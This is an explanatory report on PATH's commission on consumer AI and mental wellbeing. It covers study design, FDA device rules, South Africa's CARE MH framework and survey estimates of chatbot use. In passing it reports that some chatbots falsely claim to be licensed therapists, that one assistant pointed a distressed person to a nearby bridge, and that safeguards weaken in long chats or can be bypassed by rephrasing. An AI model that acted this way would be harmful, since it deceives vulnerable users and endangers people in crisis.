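# PATH's Consumer AI and Mental Wellbeing Commission

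## The commission and the organisation behind it

PATH, a global health nonprofit with headquarters in Seattle, launched the Consumer AI and Mental Wellbeing Commission in November 2026. Consumer AI means AI products that people use directly, without a clinician or health service providing them. These include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, companion chatbots, and apps for mood or stress. On the commission's web page, PATH says it started the project because millions of people now turn to AI for mental health support, while the evidence on "what these tools do, for whom, and at what risk" has fallen behind. PATH describes the commission as global and says it aims to close that gap. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no information on its members, chairs, funders, methods, timetable or planned outputs.

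Others share the worry. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) reports that more than 30 experts at a World Health Organization workshop before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026 discussed young people's growing use of generative AI tools "neither designed nor tested for mental health". (Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing data and produces new content.) *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026) points out that a chatbot may be some people's main or only source of support. The British charity Mind has a separate commission on mental health in the age of AI.

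The three parts of PATH's question require different evidence. To learn what a tool does, a researcher has to estimate how its users would have fared without it. Answering "for whom" requires results for particular groups, since an average can hide people who got worse. Measuring risk requires counting both the people harmed and the people who used the tool, and the second count is often harder to get.

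### PATH and its work on AI

Three family planning researchers, Mahoney, Perkin and Gordon Duncan, founded PATH in 1977, as the organisation recounts in its 40th-anniversary history. They had $92,000 of seed money, according to the Hilton Foundation's *PATH 2009*. The organisation initially focused only on contraceptive technology and was called the Program for the Introduction and Adaptation of Contraceptive Technology. In 1980 it widened its mission to other public health needs in developing countries and became the Program for Appropriate Technology in Health. It dropped the long form of its name in 2014. PATH has more than 1,700 staff and works in more than 70 countries. Foundation and government grants for particular projects supply the largest part of its budget, and it makes no grants to other organisations.

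PATH (2026) explains that "appropriate technology" meant tools that were practical and affordable for their users. Axios' *AI therapy is booming* (2026) gives examples: a compact generator that makes disinfectant from salt, water and electricity, a low-cost balloon that stops bleeding after childbirth, and an inexpensive device that helps newborns breathe. PATH also co-led the partnership that developed MenAfriVac, a vaccine against meningitis A. These products reach patients through health workers and keep a fixed form that researchers can test, whereas a chatbot reaches users directly on their phones and can be changed overnight by its maker.

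PATH's page *Artificial intelligence* divides its AI programme into three strands: health care, scientific discovery and the "enabling environment", which covers markets, regulation and infrastructure. PATH's website lists the commission under this programme. *From pilots to systems* describes PATH's new regional centres for AI, data and digital innovation in Africa and Asia Pacific. PATH and the research funder Wellcome have also helped South Africa's health products regulator draw up a framework for AI in mental health.

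Bilal Mateen has led PATH's AI work since 2024 as its first chief AI officer. According to his PATH biography, *Bilal Mateen*, he is a physician who trained at University College London and earned a doctorate at King's College London. He was clinical technology lead at Wellcome, where his team funded freely shared digital tools for three health problems, including mental health. He later ran Digital Square, which helps health ministries in Africa and Asia plan, buy and install technology. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed him to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess how AI is changing economies and societies. More than 2,600 people had applied (PATH, 2026).

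Mateen, PATH's AI chief, told Axios that nobody would give a child an untested vaccine or drug, and that AI tools in mental health should meet the same standard. The Conduit's *AI and the future of mental health* summarises a keynote in which he named three gaps in oversight. Health systems in the UK keep no systematic log of the AI tools that clinicians recommend. Regulators often hear of a problem only after someone has been harmed; his example was a digital assistant that told a distressed person where to find the nearest bridge. AI products also keep changing after approval, but the rules are written for products that stay the same. If even the tools that clinicians recommend go unlogged, the ones people find for themselves must be even harder to track.

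PATH is a different organisation from The Path, a commercial AI therapy app. The Path (2026) announced $14.3 million in seed funding in May 2026, and its founders include the author Tony Robbins.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The chatbots at issue run on large language models, programs that companies train on vast amounts of text, including, as Michigan Public (2026) puts it, much of the internet. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it becomes good at predicting how a stretch of text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

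p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T, the "temperature", is a setting the operator chooses. The program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. A reply of 200 words takes a few hundred draws.

A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation, so companies train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements about which of two replies is better. This second stage gives an assistant its manner and shapes how it responds when a user mentions suicide. It makes some replies more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

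The random draw is one reason the same message can get different answers. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the program picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it picks the highest-scoring token about 87% of the time and the lowest-scoring one less than 2% of the time. Each token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next, so one unusual draw early in a reply can change the rest of it.

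A model's answers vary partly by chance and partly because two people who type the same sentence rarely give it the same input. The model also receives the company's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and, in some products, notes from earlier chats. Leibowicz and Saltz write that some AI companies have documented safeguards becoming less effective over long conversations, and that users can get round them by rephrasing a request. Companies also replace the underlying model from time to time, sometimes without changing the product's name, so within months a study may describe a model that nobody can use any more.

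This makes testing harder than it looks. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain message once in every 1,000 tries, a tester who sends the message ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. But a service that receives the message a million times will give that answer about 1,000 times.

### What each kind of study can show

One example from PATH's own research in Kenya is AI Consult, although this tool is for clinicians. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to check the notes that a clinician types during a visit. Michigan Public reports that Njeri, a clinician, credits the tool with catching a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication.

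In a medical journal, this story would be a case report, a detailed account of what happened to one patient. Case reports are quick and can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but they lack a comparison. Njeri's belief that the child "would have just gone home" is a well-informed judgement about a visit that never took place, and the story includes no count of the visits in which the tool added nothing or misled someone. Accounts of a person who fell ill or died after long conversations with a chatbot have the same limits. They can establish that the conversations took place, and sometimes what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot show how often such things happen and can seldom show what would have happened otherwise.

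In an observational study, researchers record who uses a tool and how those people fare, without deciding who gets it. Such studies can cover very large populations and run for years. Their weakness is that people choose for themselves whether to use the tool. If a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought it out, or something else, such as a bereavement, may have led to both. Following the same people over time helps show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Researchers can also compare users with non-users of similar age, income and health, but they can adjust only for differences they have measured.

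A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people at random to receive a treatment or to join a control group, which goes without it or gets something else. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference that chance would not readily produce can be attributed to the treatment.

PATH (2025) announced its trial of AI Consult in March 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with Mateen as last author. The trial ran in 16 primary care clinics of the Kenyan company Penda Health. It randomised clinicians rather than patients, a cluster design that keeps clinicians from applying what they learn from the tool to patients in the control group. Of 103 clinicians, 52 had the tool and 51 used the same record system with the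 tool switched off, according to ReachMD. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

ReachMD reports that it had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 107 failures against 97, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. A simple calculation that ignores the clustering gives a plausible range from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

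Clinicians' work did improve. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes better notes and better recommendations. An earlier evaluation at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Mateen, quoted by Epocrates, said that turning such gains into "measurable patient benefit is much more challenging". The same applies to chatbots, since having experts grade the replies is far easier than finding out whether the people who read them feel or function better months later.

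The result itself applies less well to consumer AI. Patients in the Kenyan trial never saw the AI, and clinicians kept full responsibility for every decision, a check that consumer AI removes. It is also hard to keep a clean control group in a trial of consumer AI, because participants assigned to go without a chatbot can open one on their own phones.

The other obstacle is sample size. Epocrates estimates that detecting a modest gain in a setting like Penda's would take more than 100,000 patients. That is consistent with a standard calculation, in which a trial needs about 92,000 patients, before any allowance for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.75%. Testing whether the effect differs between groups takes even more people. If the difference between two equal halves of the sample, such as women and men, is as large as the overall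 effect, detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Mood and stress are easier to study, because everyone in a trial has a score and researchers need not wait for rare events. But if a grave harm affects one user in 10,000 over a year, a year-long trial that gives a chatbot to 5,000 people will more likely than not record no cases. For harms that rare, researchers have to rely mostly on case reports and observational records.

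## What counts as consumer AI, and where medical regulation stops

A product counts as consumer AI if it reaches people directly. Four kinds matter for mental health, and they differ mainly in the purpose their makers sell them for.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots for any task, from writing a job application to talking about a panic attack. Companion apps offer a friend, partner or character to talk to. Wellness apps offer help with mood or stress and make no claim to treat an illness. One of these is Ash, from Slingshot AI. The company's psychologist Thomas Hull described it to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as support for stress and relationship problems, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

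The fourth kind consists of chatbots that a regulator has authorised as medical devices, or whose makers want them authorised. The US has not yet authorised any. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use some AI, but none that use generative AI. One company working towards authorisation is Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by phone. CBT is a structured treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Limbic is in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use before their products are authorised.

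Only some products of this fourth kind would be consumer AI, such as a chatbot that people can buy over the counter rather than one that a doctor prescribes. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) says that the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices by then. None used AI, and most were available only on prescription. It estimates that there are tens of thousands of mental health apps on the market. Most are wellness apps that the agency has never reviewed.

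Kacie Kelly, a speaker quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), warned against governing general chatbots and therapy tools as if they were interchangeable. She argued that purpose-built tools are structured and testable, whereas a general system shifts from one interaction to the next. The distinction is fair, but it is a matter of degree, because a therapy chatbot may also run on a language model, though its maker can restrict what it does and test it for one job.

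### How the intended-purpose test works

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on the use its maker claims for it, known as its "intended purpose" or, in US law, its "intended use". Under British guidance, what the product actually does also matters, as Manufacturing Chemist's *Regulating innovation* explains.

1. Establish the purpose. The agency looks for the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling, or of their representatives. Their statements count as evidence, and so do the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it.
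2. Compare that purpose with the legal definition. A product is a device if its maker means it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body by other than chemical means.
3. Check the exclusions. Since December 2016 the law has exempted software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided that this purpose has nothing to do with a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the exemption.
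4. Judge the risk. For some low-risk devices the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion.
5. Assign the rest to a class and a route. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. For a device of low to moderate risk, the maker can show that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market, or ask for a new category if nothing comparable exists. High-risk devices need a full demonstration of safety and effectiveness of their own.

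Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gave an example of each outcome. An app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that helps patients diagnosed with anxiety keep up their coping skills, by offering a "Skill of the Day" when they feel worse, falls under enforcement discretion. An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside clinician-supervised treatment, needs review.

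The first two apps could put nearly the same words on the screen, but the second falls under medical regulation because its maker offers it to people with a diagnosis. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" among the FDA's examples of general wellness. Makers of wellness apps can therefore promise calm, but not relief from an anxiety disorder. According to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026), many AI companies try to stay outside FDA regulation by positioning their products this way.

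They have reason to, because review is expensive. For a mental health device, the FDA expects well-controlled trials, typically randomised. People in mental health studies often improve on a placebo, so the comparison group should get a sham version that matches the real product except for the therapeutic element. Once the product is on sale, the maker must report certain harms and faults. It also needs the agency's agreement to significant changes, either one at a time or through a plan approved in advance, which is awkward for software whose underlying model may change every few months.

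### The same conversation under different rules

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical chatbot built on a large language model, which doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says the panel saw benefits, such as earlier access to therapy in rural areas, and wanted a good deal of evidence. Members thought a waitlist control, a comparison group that waits for treatment, might not be good enough. According to the fuller FDA minutes, they also asked for measures of how well patients function, counts of the safety events that the chatbot missed, and testing that starts under a clinician's supervision.

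The agency then loosened the scenario in three stages. First, the maker would sell the chatbot over the counter to people who already had a diagnosis. Next, the chatbot would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. Finally, it would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness in people who felt sad and had not seen a professional. The committee considered the final version the riskiest and said it would need a very high standard of evidence.

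Yet that final version is already close to what happens when a person who feels low and has not seen a doctor opens a general-purpose assistant. The assistant's maker does not have to run a trial for the FDA, because it has not offered the product as a diagnosis or a treatment. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the meeting that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. MedTech Dive notes that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview.

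There is some logic to regulating products by their medical claims. A claim that an app treats depression may lead someone to put off seeing a doctor, and National Law Review describes the FDA as wary of software with that effect. Trials can also test claims, and companies know in advance which claims will bring them under review. But a bad reply to a suicidal user is no less dangerous when it comes from a product that makes no medical claim.

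The FDA has not yet said whether it will change where medical device regulation stops. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which would grade risk by how strongly a product directs its user and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The paper leaves open which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not a change of policy. More than 500 comments offering competing advice had come in by the time RAPS published *GenAI*.

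Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington's lawyers think the guidance could take months or years. The agency also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as ["under construction"]. The evidence guidance should help companies that already accept they are making a device, but it will not determine which other companies are making one.

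### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose assistant for an eight-week course of CBT for depression, and the assistant provides it, with weekly exercises, homework and a symptom questionnaire. The content is close to that of the computerised therapy the FDA reviews, but here the user supplied the purpose. Without evidence that the maker intended this use, the assistant most likely falls outside medical regulation. The maker's position would weaken if it advertised the assistant for depression or built in a therapy mode, since promotion and design both count as evidence of intent.

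The FDA recognises part of this difficulty in its discussion paper. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency accepts that open-ended inputs and variable outputs make it harder to confine a product to its intended use. It is considering whether to assess whole conversations, because an exchange can begin with information and end with instructions. It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an answer any less directive. These questions concern products that are already devices, but they all apply to an eight-week course from a general assistant too.

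Whether a companion app with a "therapist" character counts as a medical device depends on who made the claim. If the company wrote the character and advertises it for depression, the intent is plainly the company's, and the FDA gives "AI therapists" as an example of a new kind of mental health device. If a user created the character and the model claims to hold a licence, the intent is much less clear. The FDA's test concerns the people responsible for labelling and their representatives, and it is uncertain whether a sentence that a model generates counts as theirs. A "therapist" that only discusses break-ups is even harder to classify, because heartbreak is not a disease.

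William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin told the FDA committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Other laws may apply to such products before medical device regulation does. National Law Review describes actions by state attorneys general alleging that AI tools act as unlicensed medical professionals, an allegation they can make whether or not the product is a medical device.

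The third case is a wellness app that detects suicidal statements. If it only displays a crisis line after certain phrases, it probably remains a wellness app. If its maker advertises that it can assess suicide risk, it begins to look like a diagnostic device, a category in which the FDA includes assessing and monitoring patients. The agency's working definition of a mental health device also includes uses that "increase a patient's access to mental health professionals", which comes close to describing a button that connects a user to a counsellor. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, warns that functions, as well as claims, can bring low-risk software under FDA oversight.

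This creates a bad incentive, because an app without crisis detection is more dangerous but is in a simpler legal position. The FDA could remove the incentive by stating that crisis detection does not, by itself, turn a wellness app into a medical device.

Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, a US nonprofit, told the FDA committee that the line between wellness and treatment is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Slingshot's Hull disagreed, saying that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose and that they should also have professional care. His company has an obvious interest in that position. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed such warnings, and if she is right, the warnings protect the company better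 than the user.

### CARE MH

South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, is trying to make it harder to avoid medical regulation by labelling a product as wellness. On 19 November 2025, at the G20 Social Summit in Johannesburg, SAHPRA and PATH launched the Comprehensive AI Regulation and Evaluation for Mental Health programme, or CARE MH, with funding from Wellcome. The headline of their announcement referred to the world's first AI framework for mental health, although they were launching a programme to write one.

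The framework is to set out how developers must evaluate AI tools for safety, inclusivity and effectiveness before SAHPRA allows them on the market. Christelna Reynecke, SAHPRA's chief operations officer, called it Africa's first framework for AI in mental health "linked directly to market authorization". She hopes it will lead to rules for AI across health care. Medical Brief reported that SAHPRA had already outlined how it would regulate other AI tools, from imaging software to wearable monitors.

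The partners plan to develop and test the framework in South Africa, then extend it to other African countries and beyond. Their advisers include the African Health Research Institute, Audere Africa, the Wits Health Consortium, the universities of Birmingham and Washington, a British research centre on medical AI regulation, and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA.

In February 2026, Axios reported that South African regulators planned to apply the framework, which was still in development, to companies that market AI platforms as mental health tools. Those companies would have to show that their products improve mental health outcomes, and to track, report and respond to harm. PATH's Mateen said that companies should not be able to avoid these requirements by branding a product as a "well-being" tool. The requirement to improve outcomes is demanding, as PATH's own trial in Kenya showed.

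Mateen's point about branding is the most ambitious part of the plan and the hardest to put into practice. The worry behind it is real, and Devex's *Can AI safely support mental health?*, a podcast made in partnership with PATH, introduces the subject with unregulated tools that have begun making treatment claims. But to look past a label, a regulator must judge the product by something else, such as its design or the people its advertising targets, and decide how much of that evidence is enough. The rule would have to cover apps that offer therapy without calling it that, but not meditation timers.

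Even a well-drafted rule would not cover most of what people do with consumer AI. A company seeks market authorisation for a particular product with a particular purpose. Makers of general-purpose assistants claim no mental health purpose, and makers of companion apps may promise only companionship, so neither has anything to apply for. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), which announces a British scheme to test ways of regulating such tools, acknowledges that some chatbots people use for support may fall under device rules and others may not. In the US, no generative AI device has authorisation, so every such chatbot is currently either outside the system or in a pilot.

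This matters for PATH's commission because authorisation generates evidence. Companies must run trials to get it, then report harms and track changes. Device law requires none of this for assistants and companion apps that fall outside it. CARE MH could still help by setting a standard for good evidence, but it cannot produce evidence about products whose makers never apply for authorisation, and the commission's question is most open for those products.

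### Should regulation follow use?

Some critics want to change the test. Sneha Dave, who runs Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. She argued that young people already use them for mental health support, with no evidence that they are safe or effective. Her colleague Luis Gil Abinader told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. On this view, the risk arises in the conversation, so a company should not be able to avoid its duties by not mentioning how customers use its product.

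Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot and tested it in a randomised trial, asked the FDA to take account of the widespread unregulated use of language models. He also warned against rigid rules that tie each tool to one diagnosis or to a prescription. If purpose-built tools face years of review while general assistants face none, people will use the assistants in the meantime. The intended-purpose test then places its heaviest burden on the developers most willing to have their tools tested, including Jacobson.

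One objection to a test based on use is that it would make every general assistant a medical device. People ask assistants about depression, but also about insomnia, back pain and diabetes. A single product would be a device for all of these, and its maker might need evidence for each condition and a new review whenever the model changed. People also find comfort in diaries and novels, which nobody wants the FDA to regulate. Companies might respond by making their assistants refuse to discuss distress, which would hurt people who have no other help. Zuckerman, who favours stricter rules, described the FDA as already understaffed.

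Another objection is legal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce insists in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that "device" should not include functions outside the statutory definition. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the cost, but it is right that the FDA cannot rewrite the law. A test based purely on use would probably need an act of Congress.

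Supporters can answer that the FDA already regulates software by function, so it could require a company to provide evidence about mental health conversations without reviewing the whole assistant. The argument is limited because a general assistant uses the same model to write job applications and answer messages about panic attacks, with no separate therapy module that a regulator could isolate. Outsiders can still test how the model handles a particular kind of conversation. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked the FDA to require interfaces that let independent researchers simulate a crisis and see how a model responds.

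Another answer is that companies can foresee this use. A company that trains its assistant to respond carefully to suicidal users can hardly claim it never expected any. This is a strong moral argument, but it would backfire as a legal test because it would treat safety work as proof of medical intent. Companies that did no safety work would be rewarded, much like the wellness app that is legally better off without crisis detection.

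The most promising reply is to set duties that don't depend on whether a product counts as a medical device. If many people use a product for mental health support, rules could require its company to let outsiders test it, report serious harms and publish what it knows, without requiring a trial before each release. Products that claim to diagnose or treat would still need full review. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily suggested to the committee a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, from wellness coaching to fully autonomous diagnosis. Duties could increase along that scale. The objection that every assistant would become a medical device has little force against such a scheme.

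Such a scheme would still need a threshold for how much mental health use triggers the duties. Surveys can give a rough estimate, but the company that runs a chatbot holds the detailed records of what people discuss with it, and would have good reason to prefer a low count.

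## Who uses these tools, and whom the studies leave out

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support vary so much that no single figure is very reliable. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review that found figures from 3% to 70% of AI users and estimated the share at roughly 27%. Two US samples of about 1,800 adults gave 24% and 35%, while a smaller study of 393 adults gave 47%. In early 2024, only 5% of 428 US students said they had sought such support from a chatbot. In the paper's own sample of first-year applied psychology students, 40% had some experience of it.

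Part of that spread is real growth, since chatbots became far more common after early 2024. But surveys of similar people over similar periods also differ, sometimes by a factor of nine, which growth alone is unlikely to explain.

### Why the counts differ

Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues at the University of Bath asked students whether they had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. One in four of the 2,020 who took part said yes (University of Bath, *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support*, 2026), or 25.1% according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026). But only 8.6% viewed the AI as a personal therapist or coach (Waterman, *One in four students use AI for mental health support*, 2026). Readers would get very different ideas of student life depending on which figure a newspaper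 reported.

Wording has the same effect in other surveys. Particle.news' *Two in Five English Teens Use AI Chatbots for Advice or Company* reports on a survey of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England by the youth charity OnSide. It found that 39% had turned to a chatbot for advice, support or company, but only 11% for mental health support. The broadest wording gives the highest figures. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of the people aged 11 to 25 whom Ipsos BVA surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed "intimate or personal matters" with a chatbot. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend has discussed a personal matter, but few people would call that mental health support.

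The largest disagreement is between two studies of British teenagers. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 surveyed in England and Wales had used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year. An Oxford study, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), reports that 2.7% of 24,132 students in England had done so. Both samples are large and both studies asked about the past year, so neither chance nor the length of the period can explain the gap. The Oxford study counted only general-purpose assistants, which would leave out companion apps. Differences in ages, recruitment, survey dates and exact questions may also have mattered. Without a survey that puts both questions to the same pupils, we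 cannot tell which figure is more accurate or whether they measure the same behaviour.

Definitions of the product differ too. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026. Its report *Talking to machines* says that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. In the US, a survey of 1,060 teenagers for the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% had used AI companions at least once, according to Digital Journal. This ninefold gap is more likely to come from the surveys drawing the line between assistant and companion in different places than from American teenagers being that much more interested in companions. eSafety notes that the line is blurring.

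Some percentages leave out people who have never used a chatbot. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, found that 23% of children who had used a chatbot had sought advice from one, on anything from clothes to mental health. If half of all children had used a chatbot, those who had sought advice would make up 11.5% of all children.

The share of people counted as users depends heavily on the period a survey asks about. In the Common Sense survey, 72% had used a companion at least once, but 52% did so a few times a month. Suppose that 1% of people talk to a chatbot about their mental health in any given week. If they are the same people every week, the yearly figure is also 1%. If instead everybody has an independent 1% chance each week, the share who do it at least once in n weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 23% over six months and 41% over a year. The true yearly figure would be somewhere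 between 1% and 41%, so it is a poor measure of how many people rely on a chatbot regularly.

The survey's results also depend on who responded. The Bath researchers invited every student, and 9.1% took part, which implies about 22,200 invitations. About 507 respondents had used AI for support. The true share could range from 2.3%, if none of the students who didn't respond had done so, to 93%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but a modest difference would still matter. If the students who didn't respond used AI for support half as often as those who did, the figure for the whole university would be about 14%. The researchers warn that a study at one university may not represent students across the UK, and they are now preparing a national study.

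*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a US panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. These figures are a reasonable middle estimate for young Americans, since "mental health advice" is narrower than "personal matters" but still covers people who don't think of a chatbot as a therapist. Neuroscience News describes a study of 675 students at two institutions that found a similar share, 18%.

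### Counting people and counting messages

Companies can avoid some of these problems because they have records of the conversations. In 2025 Anthropic used an automated tool to sort several million conversations with Claude and found that 2.9% were "affective", its term for conversations in which people sought emotional or psychological support, including advice on relationships, coaching and companionship. OpenAI researchers and academic economists classified a sample of ChatGPT messages the same year and put 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. Both percentages are much lower than the survey figures, but that does not necessarily mean the surveys are wrong.

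They can all be right. Imagine 1,000 people who each send a chatbot 100 messages a month. A quarter of them, 250 people, sometimes use it for support, and each sends eight such messages. That makes 2,000 messages about support out of 100,000, or 2%, although 25% of users seek support. When everybody sends the same number of messages, the rule is

share of messages = share of users × share of those users' messages that concern support

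or 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 in this case. In practice some people send thousands of messages about computer code, which pushes the share of messages lower still.

The share of users who discuss their troubles can't be calculated from the share of messages alone. A company would see the same 2% of messages if 2% of its users talked only about their troubles or if every user did so in one message out of 50. These would be very different situations for public health. Even a published share of users can hide how unevenly they behave. In the example, ten people who talk about nothing else could account for half of the 2,000 messages, leaving the other 240 with about four each, and any study of heavy use would need to identify those ten.

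The choice of unit also affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages, so a three-hour conversation about a bereavement counted the same as a single question about a recipe in Anthropic's data, but counted for more in OpenAI's. Classification makes comparison harder too, because a request for help with a letter to an estranged sister could reasonably go under writing or relationships.

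Even a small percentage of ChatGPT users is a lot of people. Mills Rodrigo cites OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly users. If one in 20 sought support in a given week, that would be more than 45 million people. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis are shares of weekly users, which makes them more useful than a share of messages for estimating how many people are affected.

Company logs also have gaps. OpenAI's researchers excluded people who had said they were under 18, and Anthropic requires its users to be adults, so we can learn little about children from either analysis. The logs record only what a person typed on one service, so researchers can't tell from them whether that person was seeing a therapist, used other chatbots, or felt any better the next day.

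### Who the users are

Surveys are better for comparing groups than for measuring totals, because everyone answers the same question. Wording that inflates one group's figure probably inflates the others' too. These comparisons point fairly consistently to higher use among people who are struggling.

At Bath, more than a third of students with very low wellbeing had used AI for support, compared with a quarter of students overall, and students with a declared disability were also more likely to have done so. Okechukwu and colleagues found low use overall, but it was concentrated among minoritised and more vulnerable pupils. The typical person seeking support from a chatbot therefore has poorer wellbeing than the typical chatbot user, so safety figures averaged over all users will understate the risk to people seeking support. These findings do not show that chatbots made anyone unwell.

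Use also varies with age, though not all users are teenagers. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a Censuswide poll in which 37% of UK adults said they had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. The share was 64% among people aged 25 to 34 and 15% among those aged 55 and over. Including "wellbeing" in the question probably raised all of these figures, but is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference between age groups.

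Mills Rodrigo quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei on "relational drift", in which people start using a chatbot for work or school and their conversations gradually become personal. These users may not think of themselves as seeking support, so a survey that asks about seeking support could miss them. Studies that recruit through clinics or therapy apps would miss them too.

### Sixteen countries

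In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published one of the broadest surveys. It drew on 15,925 interviews with people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, held between 28 May and 21 August, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% to ask for advice and 33% as a companion.

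Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* explains that these figures are medians across countries. Gallup calculated a percentage for each country and took the middle value, so a small country counts as much as a large one. The 33% therefore describes a middling country in the survey, and does not mean that a third of all young people in those countries have an AI companion. The 68% is not a measure of mental health support, because the question covered advice on any worry or decision, which could include what to study.

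Daily AI use varied widely by country, from 20% in the US and UK to 39% in Brazil. Among young people who used AI as a companion, 45% of Australians rated the experience as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles. AI companionship was more common among those with friends they knew only online (42%) than among everyone else (26%). It was also associated with more loneliness, although the researchers say they cannot tell which causes which.

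An earlier survey by the same Boston laboratory, the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, covered nearly 2,850 teenagers. It found that 46% of those in Brazil used chatbots daily, compared with 36% in the US and 20% in France. In both surveys, young Brazilians used AI more than young Americans, but the American figures differ by 16 percentage points, which may be partly because the age groups differed. The ranking of countries looks more reliable than the percentages.

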